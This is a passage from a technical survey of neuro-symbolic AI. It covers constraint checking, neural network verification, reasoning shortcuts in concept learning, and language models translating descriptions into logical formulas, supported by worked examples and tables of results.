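A system can also learn rules in a form that people can read. In *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023), a network learns which pairs of Sudoku cells must differ and passes these constraints to a solver. It solved every test puzzle, and a person can compare the learned constraints with the real rules, so there is good reason to expect 100% accuracy on every Sudoku. A successor, *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), also solved all of its hard test puzzles. Both support Kong and colleagues' position because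 they use a solver, but they also show that a guarantee for all inputs doesn't always require declared rules.

### Checking each output

Kong and colleagues propose that software check the network's answer against the constraints and return it if it passes. Otherwise the network may try again with information about what went wrong, and if it keeps failing, a conventional solver supplies the answer. Every returned answer would therefore satisfy the constraints. With AKOrN, answers to 89.5% of the harder puzzles would pass the first check, and the other 10.5% would need a retry or the solver.

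Their own timings show that Sudoku is a poor use of this design. The network takes about 10 milliseconds and a check takes less than a microsecond, but the solver Tdoku needs only about 3 microseconds for a typical puzzle and 42 for the hardest, so a developer could skip the network and solve every puzzle with Tdoku.

The design makes more sense if the solver is slow or can't read the input. In Kong and colleagues' example of planning delivery routes with time windows, one neural method produced infeasible routes in 38.22% of cases. A newer method that refines its routes in up to ten steps reduced this to 0.03%, so a slow solver would rarely have to run. If the input is a photograph of a Sudoku, a network has to read the digits first. The check then applies to the network's reading, so it can approve a correct solution to a misread puzzle.

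The integer program in DomiKnowS is the natural fallback for the employment constraint. If a threshold of 0.5 already gives labels that satisfy the constraint, the solver would return the same labels, so checking them first saves time without changing any prediction.

### Proof by bounds

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two output scores, A = 2x − 1 and B = x + 0.5. A label is on when its score is positive, and the constraint is A ⇒ B. A test can try many values of x but never all of them. Software can cover a whole range of x at once by computing interval bounds, which are the lowest and highest values each score can take over that range.

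| Range of x | Range of A | Range of B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved, because B is always on |
| −1 to 1 | −3 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | inconclusive |
| −1 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | proved, because A is never on |

For x between −1 and 1, the bounds allow A to be 1 while B is −0.5, which would violate the constraint. No input produces both values, since A is 1 only at x = 1 and B is −0.5 only at x = −1. The constraint holds across the whole range because A is on only when x is above 0.5, and B is then above 1. The bounds can't prove this because they treat A and B as if they could vary separately. Anything proved with bounds of this kind is true, but they often fail to prove true statements.

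Splitting the range solves the problem here, because the proofs for −1 to 0 and 0 to 1 together cover −1 to 1. The software could also bound the difference B − A = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5 throughout the range, so B is positive whenever A is. An exact solver would instead search for a counterexample, an x with 2x − 1 > 0 and x + 0.5 ≤ 0. No counterexample exists, because the first condition requires x to be above 0.5 and the second requires it to be at most −0.5.

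Real networks have layers of neurons. A common type, called ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Interval bounds are quick to compute layer by layer, but they get looser with each layer. In the worst case, an exact solver such as Marabou has to consider both cases for every neuron, which gives about a billion combinations for 30 neurons.

The developer also has to choose the set of inputs. Almost all possible pictures are noise, so most proofs about pictures cover a small neighbourhood of one picture, in which each pixel may change by at most ε. Such a neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs, but a new picture from the camera usually lies outside every neighbourhood the developer has verified.

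### Using a network to describe the input

A developer can't define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network, the specification network, in place of a definition. If f is the network that controls the car and g is a network trained to recognise stop signs, the constraint becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate". Marabou can search for a picture x for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs a command other than "decelerate".

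Xie and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which f must assign a picture to a class whenever g recognises that class. The networks were tiny. For German traffic signs, f had 256 inputs, one for each pixel of a 16-by-16 picture, and three hidden layers of 12 neurons, while g, the specification network, had three hidden layers of 5. For handwritten digits, both networks had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 10.

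Their tool proved the constraint for all the traffic-sign networks. For digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, which exceeded the 30-minute limit. They also tried to prove that networks are confident on inputs resembling the training data and that two networks compute nearly the same function, but the tool found counterexamples to both properties every time. They ran 2,200 verification tasks on a laptop processor. The failures are unsurprising because they had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties.

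A counterexample is an input that a developer can inspect. When Xie and colleagues asked for any low-confidence input, the solver returned pictures that looked like random noise. The counterexamples were much more meaningful when they used a specification network to require that inputs resemble the training data.

Any such proof depends on the specification network. If f and g both miss a faded stop sign, the constraint holds even though the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different architectures, to make shared errors less likely. A proof would also succeed if g never output "yes", so a developer should measure how often g outputs "yes".

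### One declaration for training and proof

If the inputs are physical measurements, the developer can write the constraint directly. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) describe a language for this in *Vehicle*. Their software turns one declaration into a training loss, queries for Marabou, and code for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Their example is a car in a crosswind on a road 6 metres wide. A small network with three layers receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The declared constraint is

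if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s − r| < 1.25

The number 1.25 follows from the car's motion. Without sensor errors or a change in the wind, the car's next position would be exactly c + 2s − r. Sensor errors can shift this by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres and the wind by at most 1 metre. The car must stay within 3 metres of the middle, which leaves 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25.

Marabou proved that the network satisfies the constraint for all permitted readings. The Agda proof then shows, one time step after another, that a car with such a controller never leaves the road. This is much more useful than a bound on one network output because it covers the whole system's behaviour. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the example is a toy. For a constraint this simple, ordinary code could clip c to the permitted range, giving the same guarantee without a verifier.

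Generating the training loss and the verifier's queries from one declaration prevents a developer from training for one property and verifying another. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the two translations of the declaration are logically equivalent. Like other training penalties, the loss doesn't guarantee that the property holds, so the verifier still has to run after training.

Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, so it can't verify non-linear constraints. Its proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and this mismatch has affected the soundness of existing verifiers. Agda relies on a stored result and a fingerprint of the network file instead of rechecking Marabou's work, so the proof fails if somebody retrains the network without verifying it again.

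Other researchers are working on the connections between tools. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a version of Vehicle that exports to other proof checkers as well as Agda. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives verifiers a common query language with a formally defined meaning.

### Bounds through a network and a circuit

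*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas et al., 2025) applies bounds to systems that reason with probabilities, like DeepProbLog. The method attaches the compiled circuit to the network and passes interval bounds through both, which is possible because the circuit consists only of additions, subtractions and multiplications.

One of their examples has two driving rules: brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and either brake or accelerate but not both. One network estimates the probabilities of a red light and a car, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The probability that the rules hold is

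P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

Suppose that small changes to a picture can move "brake" between 0.6 and 0.9, "accelerate" between 0.1 and 0.4, "red" between 0.3 and 0.4, and "car" between 0.1 and 0.2. Interval bounds put P between 0.648 and 1.152. The upper bound is impossible for a probability, and it arises because the bounds ignore that "brake" and "accelerate" always add up to 1. The exact range is 0.792 to 0.963. The loose lower bound is still enough to prove that P stays above 0.5, the property that Manginas and colleagues verify.

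Exact bounds are slow to compute because the software may have to try every combination of lowest and highest values, and n probabilities have 2ⁿ combinations. To measure how much accuracy the faster method loses, Manginas and colleagues used a network that reads single digits with 98% accuracy and a circuit that adds them. The table gives the share of test cases for which each method proved that changing every pixel by up to 0.001 leaves the sum correct.

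| Number of digits | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds throughout | 90.60% | 86.11% | 81.21% | 76.67% |
| Exact bounds in the circuit | 90.60% | 86.17% | 81.33% | 78.31% |

The loss is small and the time saved is large. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the method with exact bounds in the circuit verified no five-digit cases in 72 hours. Marabou took 314 seconds per picture for the digit network alone, without the addition step.

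Manginas and colleagues also verified the two driving rules on frames from ROAD-R, using only frames that obeyed them. Both networks had six layers and received 240 by 320 pixel colour images. Each proof attempt took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change per pixel | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames proved robust | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

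The 0% may reflect bounds that are too loose rather than actual violations. But the successful proofs cover very little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, an ordinary digital picture stores them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. Even the largest change in the table is only a quarter of a step, so a proof about a stored frame covers no other picture that the camera could have stored. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and training methods that make networks easier to verify, and both would help to cover larger changes.

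The verified property is also weaker than the driving rules. If the networks give "brake" a probability of 0.45, "accelerate" 0.55, "red" 0.55 and "car" 0, then P is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.70, which is above 0.5. But the most probable labels are "red light" and "accelerate", so the car accelerates at a red light. To rule this out, a developer has to verify the decoded labels, as in the example with A and B, instead of the probability that the rules hold.

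## Does satisfying the constraints mean that the system recognised the right things?

The checks and proofs described so far compare a system's labels with one another. They don't test whether the system outputs "red light" when there is a red light. In the employment task, ordinary training connects each label to what it describes, because every label has its own training examples. With distant supervision, training uses only the final answers, and several ways of labelling the images may produce the same answers.

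In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Concepts here are the intermediate symbols, such as the digit in each image. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the shortcut fits those too. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes this as an identifiability problem, meaning that the answers don't contain enough information to single out the intended meanings. A network with a reasoning shortcut still gets the final answers right, whereas one that satisfies an implication by denying its premise fails at part of its task.

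### Two images and one bit

Suppose every image shows a 0 or a 1, and one network reads each image separately. The only training label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the digits in two images, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network can map the two kinds of image to symbols in four ways. The table shows each mapping's answers for the pairs 0 0, 0 1 and 1 1.

| A 0 is read as | A 1 is read as | XOR answers | AND answers |
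|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first row shows the intended mapping, which gives the correct answers. The second row swaps the digits and still gets every XOR answer right, because two digits differ exactly when their opposites differ. The XOR labels therefore don't favor either mapping during training. If the labels give AND instead, which is 1 only when both digits are 1, the swap gets 0 0 and 1 1 wrong, so only the intended mapping fits.

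van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on the XOR task 20 times. All 20 runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 learned the swap. Average accuracy on the digits was 45%, which is misleading because nine runs read almost every digit correctly and eleven read almost every digit wrongly. They also trained on a label that is 0 only when both digits are 1, which carries the same information as AND. There the network read 99.87% of the digits correctly.

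### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of shortcuts in a task. In simple form it is

shortcuts = (number of mappings α with rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Here g is a true combination of concepts, such as "0 and 1", and α(g) is the combination the network outputs for it. The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the intended mapping. It covers only mappings that always give the same combination for the same g.

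The number of shortcuts depends on the network as well as the rule. If one network reads both XOR images together, it can map each of the four combinations to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 mappings. A mapping satisfies the rule if it sends 0 0 and 1 1 each to either of those two combinations, and 0 1 and 1 0 each to either of the other two. There are 2² × 2² = 16 such mappings. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts, compared with one shortcut when the network reads the images separately.

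In general, M combinations with the same answer multiply the number of fitting mappings by Mᴹ. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone contributes a factor of ten billion. Over all 19 sums, a network that reads both images together has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings that always give the right sum. A network that reads each image separately has only one. It must read zeros correctly because only two zeros add up to 0, and it must then read every other digit correctly because zero plus a digit equals that digit.

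To test this, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on every combination of inputs until they had 30 per method that gave near-perfect answers. The table shows the share of these networks that had learned a shortcut.

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits, read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| XOR of three bits, read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
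| Either task, read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The swap from the two-image task doesn't work with three bits, because flipping all three always changes their XOR. This explains why reading each image separately was enough here, while 11 of 20 runs in the two-image task still got the digits wrong.

Incomplete data also adds shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts, and a program that counts shortcuts within a restricted class of mappings. With all the examples, 6 mappings fit the AND of three bits and 24 fit the XOR. Both results stay the same in all six orders of the bits, and XOR also stays the same when any two bits are flipped. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. For AND it rises to 336 if the example's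 answer is "no" but only to 48 if it is "yes", because a "yes" means all three bits are 1.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts, according to a theorem that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The theorem assumes unlimited data, inputs that fully determine their concepts, and concepts that fully determine the answer. It also requires that the system can't reach full confidence in an answer by mixing concepts that imply different answers. The count is the same for every framework that applies the rules correctly to definite symbols, so replacing DeepProbLog with Logic Tensor Networks doesn't remove a shortcut of this kind.

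### Right answers from wrong concepts

These are results for DeepProbLog on four tasks, as F1 scores out of 100:

| Task | Source | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | Marconato and colleagues | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| The same | Bortolotti and colleagues | 94 | 6 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kand-Logic) | Bortolotti and colleagues | 87 | 25 |
| Real driving images (BDD-OIA) | Marconato and colleagues | 71.4 | 39.4 |
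| Synthetic driving images (SDD-OIA) | Bortolotti and colleagues | 80 | 49 |

The even-and-odd task uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits for training, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can therefore mistake even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right, for example by reading 4 as 9 and 8 as 3, which also add up to 12. Random misreading can't explain a concept score of 0.1, because it would also make most sums wrong. In the rsbench experiment, DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digit symbols, so it must have used the same symbol for different digits.

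BDD-OIA is closer to a real application. From a dashcam image, the network predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a red light or an obstacle, and the rules compute which of four actions are allowed. Shortcuts don't explain all of its concept errors, because even a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3 on concepts. The network trained without those labels scored about 21 points lower, and that gap is a better estimate of the effect of the missing labels than its total error. The network trained on concept labels scored lower on the actions, 64.8 compared with 71.4, so a developer who compared the two networks only by their actions would choose the one with the lower concept score.

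Marconato and colleagues also found that, for some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of concepts for every image. Its rules were still satisfied, since DeepProbLog assigns zero probability to any action that the rules exclude.

### Reusing the concepts under a new rule

A shortcut does no harm if an application needs only the actions and neither the rules nor the kind of data ever changes. But frameworks keep knowledge separate from learning so that developers can change the rules without retraining the network, which is dangerous if the network has learned a shortcut.

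Suppose the rule for a car is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights. A developer then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. A pedestrian is crossing and the light isn't red:

| | Pedestrian | Red light | Car's rule | Ambulance's rule in an emergency |
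|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | yes | no | stop | stop |
| The network's report | no | yes | stop | go |

The software applies the new rule correctly, so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Counting violations would not reveal the error, because the action is consistent with the reported concepts. Hard enforcement wouldn't help either, since the constraints allow the prediction "red light, emergency, go".

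Bortolotti and colleagues tested such a change on SDD-OIA. DeepProbLog's action score fell from 80 to 62, and the score for Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. The scores of two neural networks without explicit rules also fell, by 9 and 46 points, so the size of a drop doesn't show how much of it came from shortcuts. A version trained on correct concepts would have been a useful comparison.

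The same confusion makes the system's explanations wrong. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, the explanation would give the reason as a red light that isn't there. The confusion also undermines any proof that uses this network as the specification network for "pedestrian".

### Detecting shortcuts with a solver

A developer can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, from April 2026, treats the search as a constraint problem whose unknowns are the symbols that the network might assign to each class of input. The developer writes the rules as conditions on these unknowns, excludes the intended mapping, and uses a solver to list any other mappings that satisfy every condition. If the solver proves that none exist, the rules determine what the symbols mean.

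One example has four classes of image, n₀ to n₃, which should map to the digits 0 to 3. The data show only that n₀ and n₃ add up to 3, as do n₁ and n₂. In the solver's language, the first condition is

```
:- value(n0, V0), value(n3, V3), V0 + V3 != 3.
```

A line that starts with `:-` forbids whatever follows it. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both conditions. One is correct, and the other seven are shortcuts. If a person labels one image of class n₀ as 0, n₃ must be 3, and only the order of n₁ and n₂ remains open until the person labels an image of n₁ or n₂. Two labels are the minimum, because one label with four possible values can't distinguish eight mappings.

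Testing a rule set by swapping pairs of symbols can miss other mappings that satisfy the rules. Suppose there are three classes, and each should map to the number after the previous class's number, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Swapping any two symbols breaks a condition, but shifting all three by one doesn't. The mappings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules, and one label is enough to choose between them.

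Deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A developer can check a proposed shortcut quickly, but proving that there is none may require an exponential search on some rule sets. The solver took about half a second or less on each of eight rsbench tasks, although it stopped after finding 10,000 mappings.

| Task | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two images | 1 | 1 |
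| Sums with digits 0 to 4 only | 2 | 0 |
| Even-and-odd sums | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations | 4 | 0 |
| Objects in 3D scenes (CLE4EVR) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kand-Logic | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 each | at least 10,000 each |

The zeros depend on the assumption that no two classes share a symbol. In the task with digits 0 to 4, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that classifies both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, gets all four sums right. Networks sometimes merge digits this way, as DeepProbLog did on the even-and-odd task, so the first column is safer to rely on unless the training prevents merging.

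The large numbers are also less alarming than they look. For the last four tasks, the solver used two to eight artificial examples instead of the full training set, and the version of Kand-Logic had fewer concepts than the original. Adding examples can only remove mappings, so more data could lower these counts, and a count of zero would stay at zero.

The method also includes a repair step, which fixes the meaning of one class at a time until only the intended mapping is left. Fixing one class was enough for XOR, and fixing two was enough for the even-and-odd sums. BDD-OIA needed all 21 fixed, so the rules and the few examples contributed almost nothing. On SDD-OIA the repair failed within 100 rounds, which is puzzling because SDD-OIA has only 21 outputs and each round should fix a new one.

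The analysis applies only if the rules are explicit and the developer can list the classes and their intended symbols. It also assumes that the network assigns one symbol to each class. If several mappings satisfy the rules, the analysis can't predict which one a network will learn.

### Remedies

Concept labels address the problem most directly. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, about the same as training on the concepts alone, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Such labels are expensive, and a few may not be enough, as Marconato and colleagues found on the even-and-odd sums. They combined labels for some concepts with two penalties that need no labels. One penalises the network for losing information needed to reconstruct the image, which discourages it from treating different digits as the same. The other, based on entropy, encourages it to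 use all the digits equally often. The table gives concept scores, and the network always read the images separately.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
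| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough for any of the systems. Reconstruction and entropy can't rule out a complete swap of even and odd digits, because the swap keeps every digit distinct and still uses every symbol. The labels can rule it out, but training on the sums may have pushed the network towards a shortcut before the labels had much effect. Together, entropy discourages merging digits and the labels rule out the swap. The best combination differs between systems, so a developer would still need some concept labels for testing.

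Training on several tasks at once worked much better where it was possible. With only three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog had a concept score of 0.0 when it learned from sums and 37.6 when it learned from products. With both, it reached 99.8, and the other two systems improved to at least 98. A sum of 5 could come from 1 + 4 or 2 + 3, but knowing that the product of the same digits is 6 leaves only 2 and 3. The second task must use the same concepts and constrain them differently, and few applications already have such a task.

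Reading each object separately takes no extra work when the input already consists of separate images. A street scene is harder, because the software first has to find the objects, and their shapes, colours and positions aren't separate inputs. Even then, the network can confuse concepts that play the same role in the rules, such as pedestrians and red lights.

Another approach ties each concept to one labelled example, called a prototype, and classifies new inputs by their similarity to the prototypes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reports that earlier systems of this kind provably reduce shortcuts if the classes are reasonably distinct, but that developers had to derive a new loss for every task.

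### The dispute over independent outputs

When the data can't determine the concepts, a system could at least give probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. For images of two different digits, an XOR model that did this would give "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" a probability of 0.5 each. An application could then ask a person before relying on either digit.

Most of the systems in this field can't represent that doubt, because they treat the network's outputs as independent. If each image has a probability of 0.5 of showing a 1, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25 under independence. The probability that the digits differ is therefore 0.5, although they are known to differ. If p and q are the probabilities that the two images show a 1, the digits differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals 1 only if one image is certainly a 1 and the other certainly a 0. Training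 for correct answers therefore pushes the network to full confidence in one reading, which may be the wrong one.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the usual losses make independent networks overconfident in this way. They also showed that the best solutions usually lie in separate regions, so gradual training can't easily move from one to another. Faronius and Dos Martires replied in 2025 that independence is not a problem in typical tasks. In their experiment, an independent model learned the right concepts and a more expressive one didn't.

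Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) accept that result but point out that the task, which had the same information as AND, has no shortcuts. They repeated it alongside XOR with three kinds of model, including a joint model, which gives a probability to each of the four combinations of digits, and a sequential model, which predicts the second digit after the first. They trained each model with semantic loss and with a "uniform" loss, which rewards spreading probability equally over all the combinations that fit the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

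| Model and loss | Digits right, no shortcut | Calibration error, no shortcut | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Joint, semantic loss | 69.3% | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform loss | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Sequential, uniform loss | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

All five gave the right final answer more than 99% of the time on both tasks. An independent model with the uniform loss failed to learn either task.

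Both sides are partly right, because assuming independence does no damage when the rules and data determine the concepts, but prevents a model from representing its uncertainty when they don't. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent model can represent every degree of uncertainty only if each combination of concept values is confusable with at most one other, and the two differ in a single concept. But removing the independence assumption wasn't enough on XOR, where the sequential model with semantic loss was just as overconfident. It also needed the uniform loss, which lowered its accuracy on the digits from 99.9% to 88.8% where there was no shortcut. A developer should therefore find out whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the loss, and a solver can check this for small rule sets.

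DeepProbLog and Scallop also assume independent facts, but a developer can add a hidden fact to the program, such as "the digits are swapped", and let the other facts depend on it. Standard test programs don't do this. A developer can instead train several models independently and compare them. If each has an even chance of learning the swap, five models will all agree only about 6% of the time, so disagreement would usually reveal the problem.

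## How does one know that the declared constraint is the right one?

Every guarantee so far applies only to the formula written in the program. If the developer declares the wrong formula, hard enforcement makes the system obey it on every input.

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small driving rule, (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward: if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. Of the eight combinations of these labels, the rule forbids only the one in which the car stays put at a green light on a clear road. A developer could get it wrong in several ways:

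| Declared formula | Combinations admitted | Of these, correct | Error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward | 7 | 7 | none | 1 |
| (green ∨ clear) ⇒ forward | 5 | 5 | too strict | 0.83 |
| no rule at all | 8 | 7 | too permissive | 0.93 |
| forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear) | 5 | 4 | both | 0.67 |

For this F1, precision is the share of admitted combinations that are correct, and recall is the share of correct combinations that the formula admits. A contradictory set of rules is the strictest possible, because it admits nothing.

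The error in the last row is easy to make. Bortolotti and colleagues say their rule means that the car "can" move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. Many readers would take this to mean that the car may move only then, which is the formula in the last row. The intended formula instead requires the car to move in that case, and it doesn't forbid driving through a red light.

The second row replaces "and" with "or" (∨). This excludes two correct combinations: waiting at a green light because the road is blocked, and waiting at a red light although the road is clear. Suppose a pedestrian is on the road at a green light, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.95 to green, 0.1 to clear and 0.1 to forward. The correct answer, in which the car waits, has a probability of 0.77, but the mistaken rule forbids it. The most probable answer the rule allows is "green, not clear,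 forward", at 0.086. A semantic probabilistic layer raises this to 0.61. The car then drives at the pedestrian, but the violation rate is zero because this answer satisfies the mistaken rule.

A wrong constraint does less damage when it is used as a penalty. Let p be the probability the network gives a training example's true labels, and suppose the formula wrongly excludes those labels. The ordinary loss is −ln p, and semantic loss with weight λ is at least −λ ln(1 − p). Their sum is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 0.1. The network becomes less confident than it should be, but its predictions can still be correct. With a weight of 1, it might settle at 0.71 for green and 0.29 for forward, and a threshold of 0.5 would still return the correct labels.

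A formula can also express exactly what the developer meant and still be false of the data. Cars sometimes stop at a green light on a clear road to let a passenger out. A semantic probabilistic layer gives the true labels of a frame showing this a probability of zero, so the training loss is infinite unless the software caps it.

### Letting a language model write the formula

Bortolotti and colleagues tested semantic loss on 18 tasks from auto-nesy-bench, which measures how well language models turn descriptions into constraints. Each task has between 9 and 102 labels, and the correct formulas have between 17 and almost 130,000 clauses. The language model receives a description of the constraint and a list of all the labels and their meanings. If the software can't parse the resulting formula, it returns the error message, and the model has up to five rounds to correct the formula.

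The same constraint can be written in many ways, so the benchmark compares formulas by the combinations that satisfy them, not by their text. It counts the combinations that satisfy the generated formula, the correct formula, and both, then calculates F1 as in the table above. It counts exactly for up to 20 labels and estimates the counts for larger tasks.

Each model worked in ten set-ups, which combined five output formats with two kinds of prompt. These are the results for five of the 11 models with detailed descriptions:

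| Model | Average F1 | Syntax errors | F1 in its best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 7.8% | 0.984 |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 3.9% | 0.991 |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 14.4% | 0.935 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 30.6% | 0.649 |
| gemma3-27b | 0.040 | 55.6% | 0.135 |

The set-up matters almost as much as the model. All 11 models are open-weight and have at most 117 billion parameters, so the best commercial models would probably do better.

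The models' average F1 was 0.575 when they wrote Python code for CPMpy, a constraint-modelling library. It was 0.364 when they wrote DIMACS directly, where every label is a number, and 0.331 when they wrote the formula with the words AND, OR and NOT. DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors, 20.5% compared with 30.3% for CPMpy, so the fact that a formula parses is weak evidence that it is correct. The ranking depends on the task. On a separate set of 1,041 logic puzzles, which state their conditions one at a time, the AND/OR/NOT format did best, at 0.920.

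Each task has a detailed and a short description. For adding two digits, the short one gives only the rule that the sum equals the first digit plus the second. The detailed one adds that each digit and the sum must have exactly one value. Without that rule, an image could be both a 3 and a 5. Detailed descriptions raised average F1 from 0.330 to 0.455. A developer who can write such a description has already specified much of the constraint.

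### What a wrong formula does to the trained system

With detailed descriptions and CPMpy, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for each of the 18 tasks, and 16 were exactly right. Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with semantic probabilistic layers built from the generated formulas. These networks' average F1 was less than 0.03 below that of networks trained with the correct formulas.

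Some formulas lowered F1 by up to 0.09 even though they were exactly right. Equivalent formulas can compile into different circuits with different numbers of trainable parameters, and Bortolotti and colleagues tuned the training separately for each formula. A small drop in F1 therefore doesn't show that the formula is wrong.

With detailed descriptions, the most harmful error was a formula that was too strict. It occurred in a version of Kand-Logic where two images contain two shapes each and must share a pattern, such as both having shapes of the same colour or both having shapes of different colours. The correct constraint admits 5,265 combinations of labels. The formula from qwen3-8b kept only 2% of them, about a hundred, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Correct formulas from the other two models gave 0.76 and 0.77, so the wrong rule probably accounts for a little over half of the drop.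 Every prediction still satisfied the correct constraint, because a formula that is only too strict admits nothing forbidden. Counting violations, even of the correct constraint, would therefore not have revealed the error.

With short descriptions, both larger models also wrote formulas that kept 2%, and F1 fell to 0.45 and 0.54. The wrong rule may not explain the whole drop either, since on Sudoku, formulas from short descriptions lowered F1 by 0.23 to 0.49 even though they were logically equivalent to the correct one.

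Using the formula from qwen3-8b as a penalty lowered F1 by only 0.05 compared with a network trained without constraints, but it also reduced the share of predictions that satisfied the correct constraint from 66% to 43%. A penalty based on the correct formula raised that share from 66% to 70%.

Permissive errors did much less harm. In the Warcraft task, the network has to mark a single path across a map of 4 by 4 cells. Two models wrote formulas that admitted 1.75 times as many combinations as the correct one. A formula that checks how many path segments meet at each cell but doesn't exclude separate closed loops would give exactly that ratio, because it admits 322 combinations instead of 184. The detailed description explicitly forbids such loops. F1 fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 and 0.86, and every test prediction was still a valid path. On CIFAR-10, two formulas from short descriptions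 admitted about 19 times too many combinations, yet the networks did as well as those trained with generated formulas that were exactly right.

Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learns to give the extra combinations a low probability. This makes sense because the training maps contain no loops, but it does not guarantee that the network will do the same for an unusual map.

In the worst case, qwen3-8b wrote a formula from the short description of ROAD-R that both admitted wrong combinations and excluded correct ones. The layer made every prediction satisfy this formula, but all of them violated the correct constraints, and F1 was 0.03.

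### Generating whole programs

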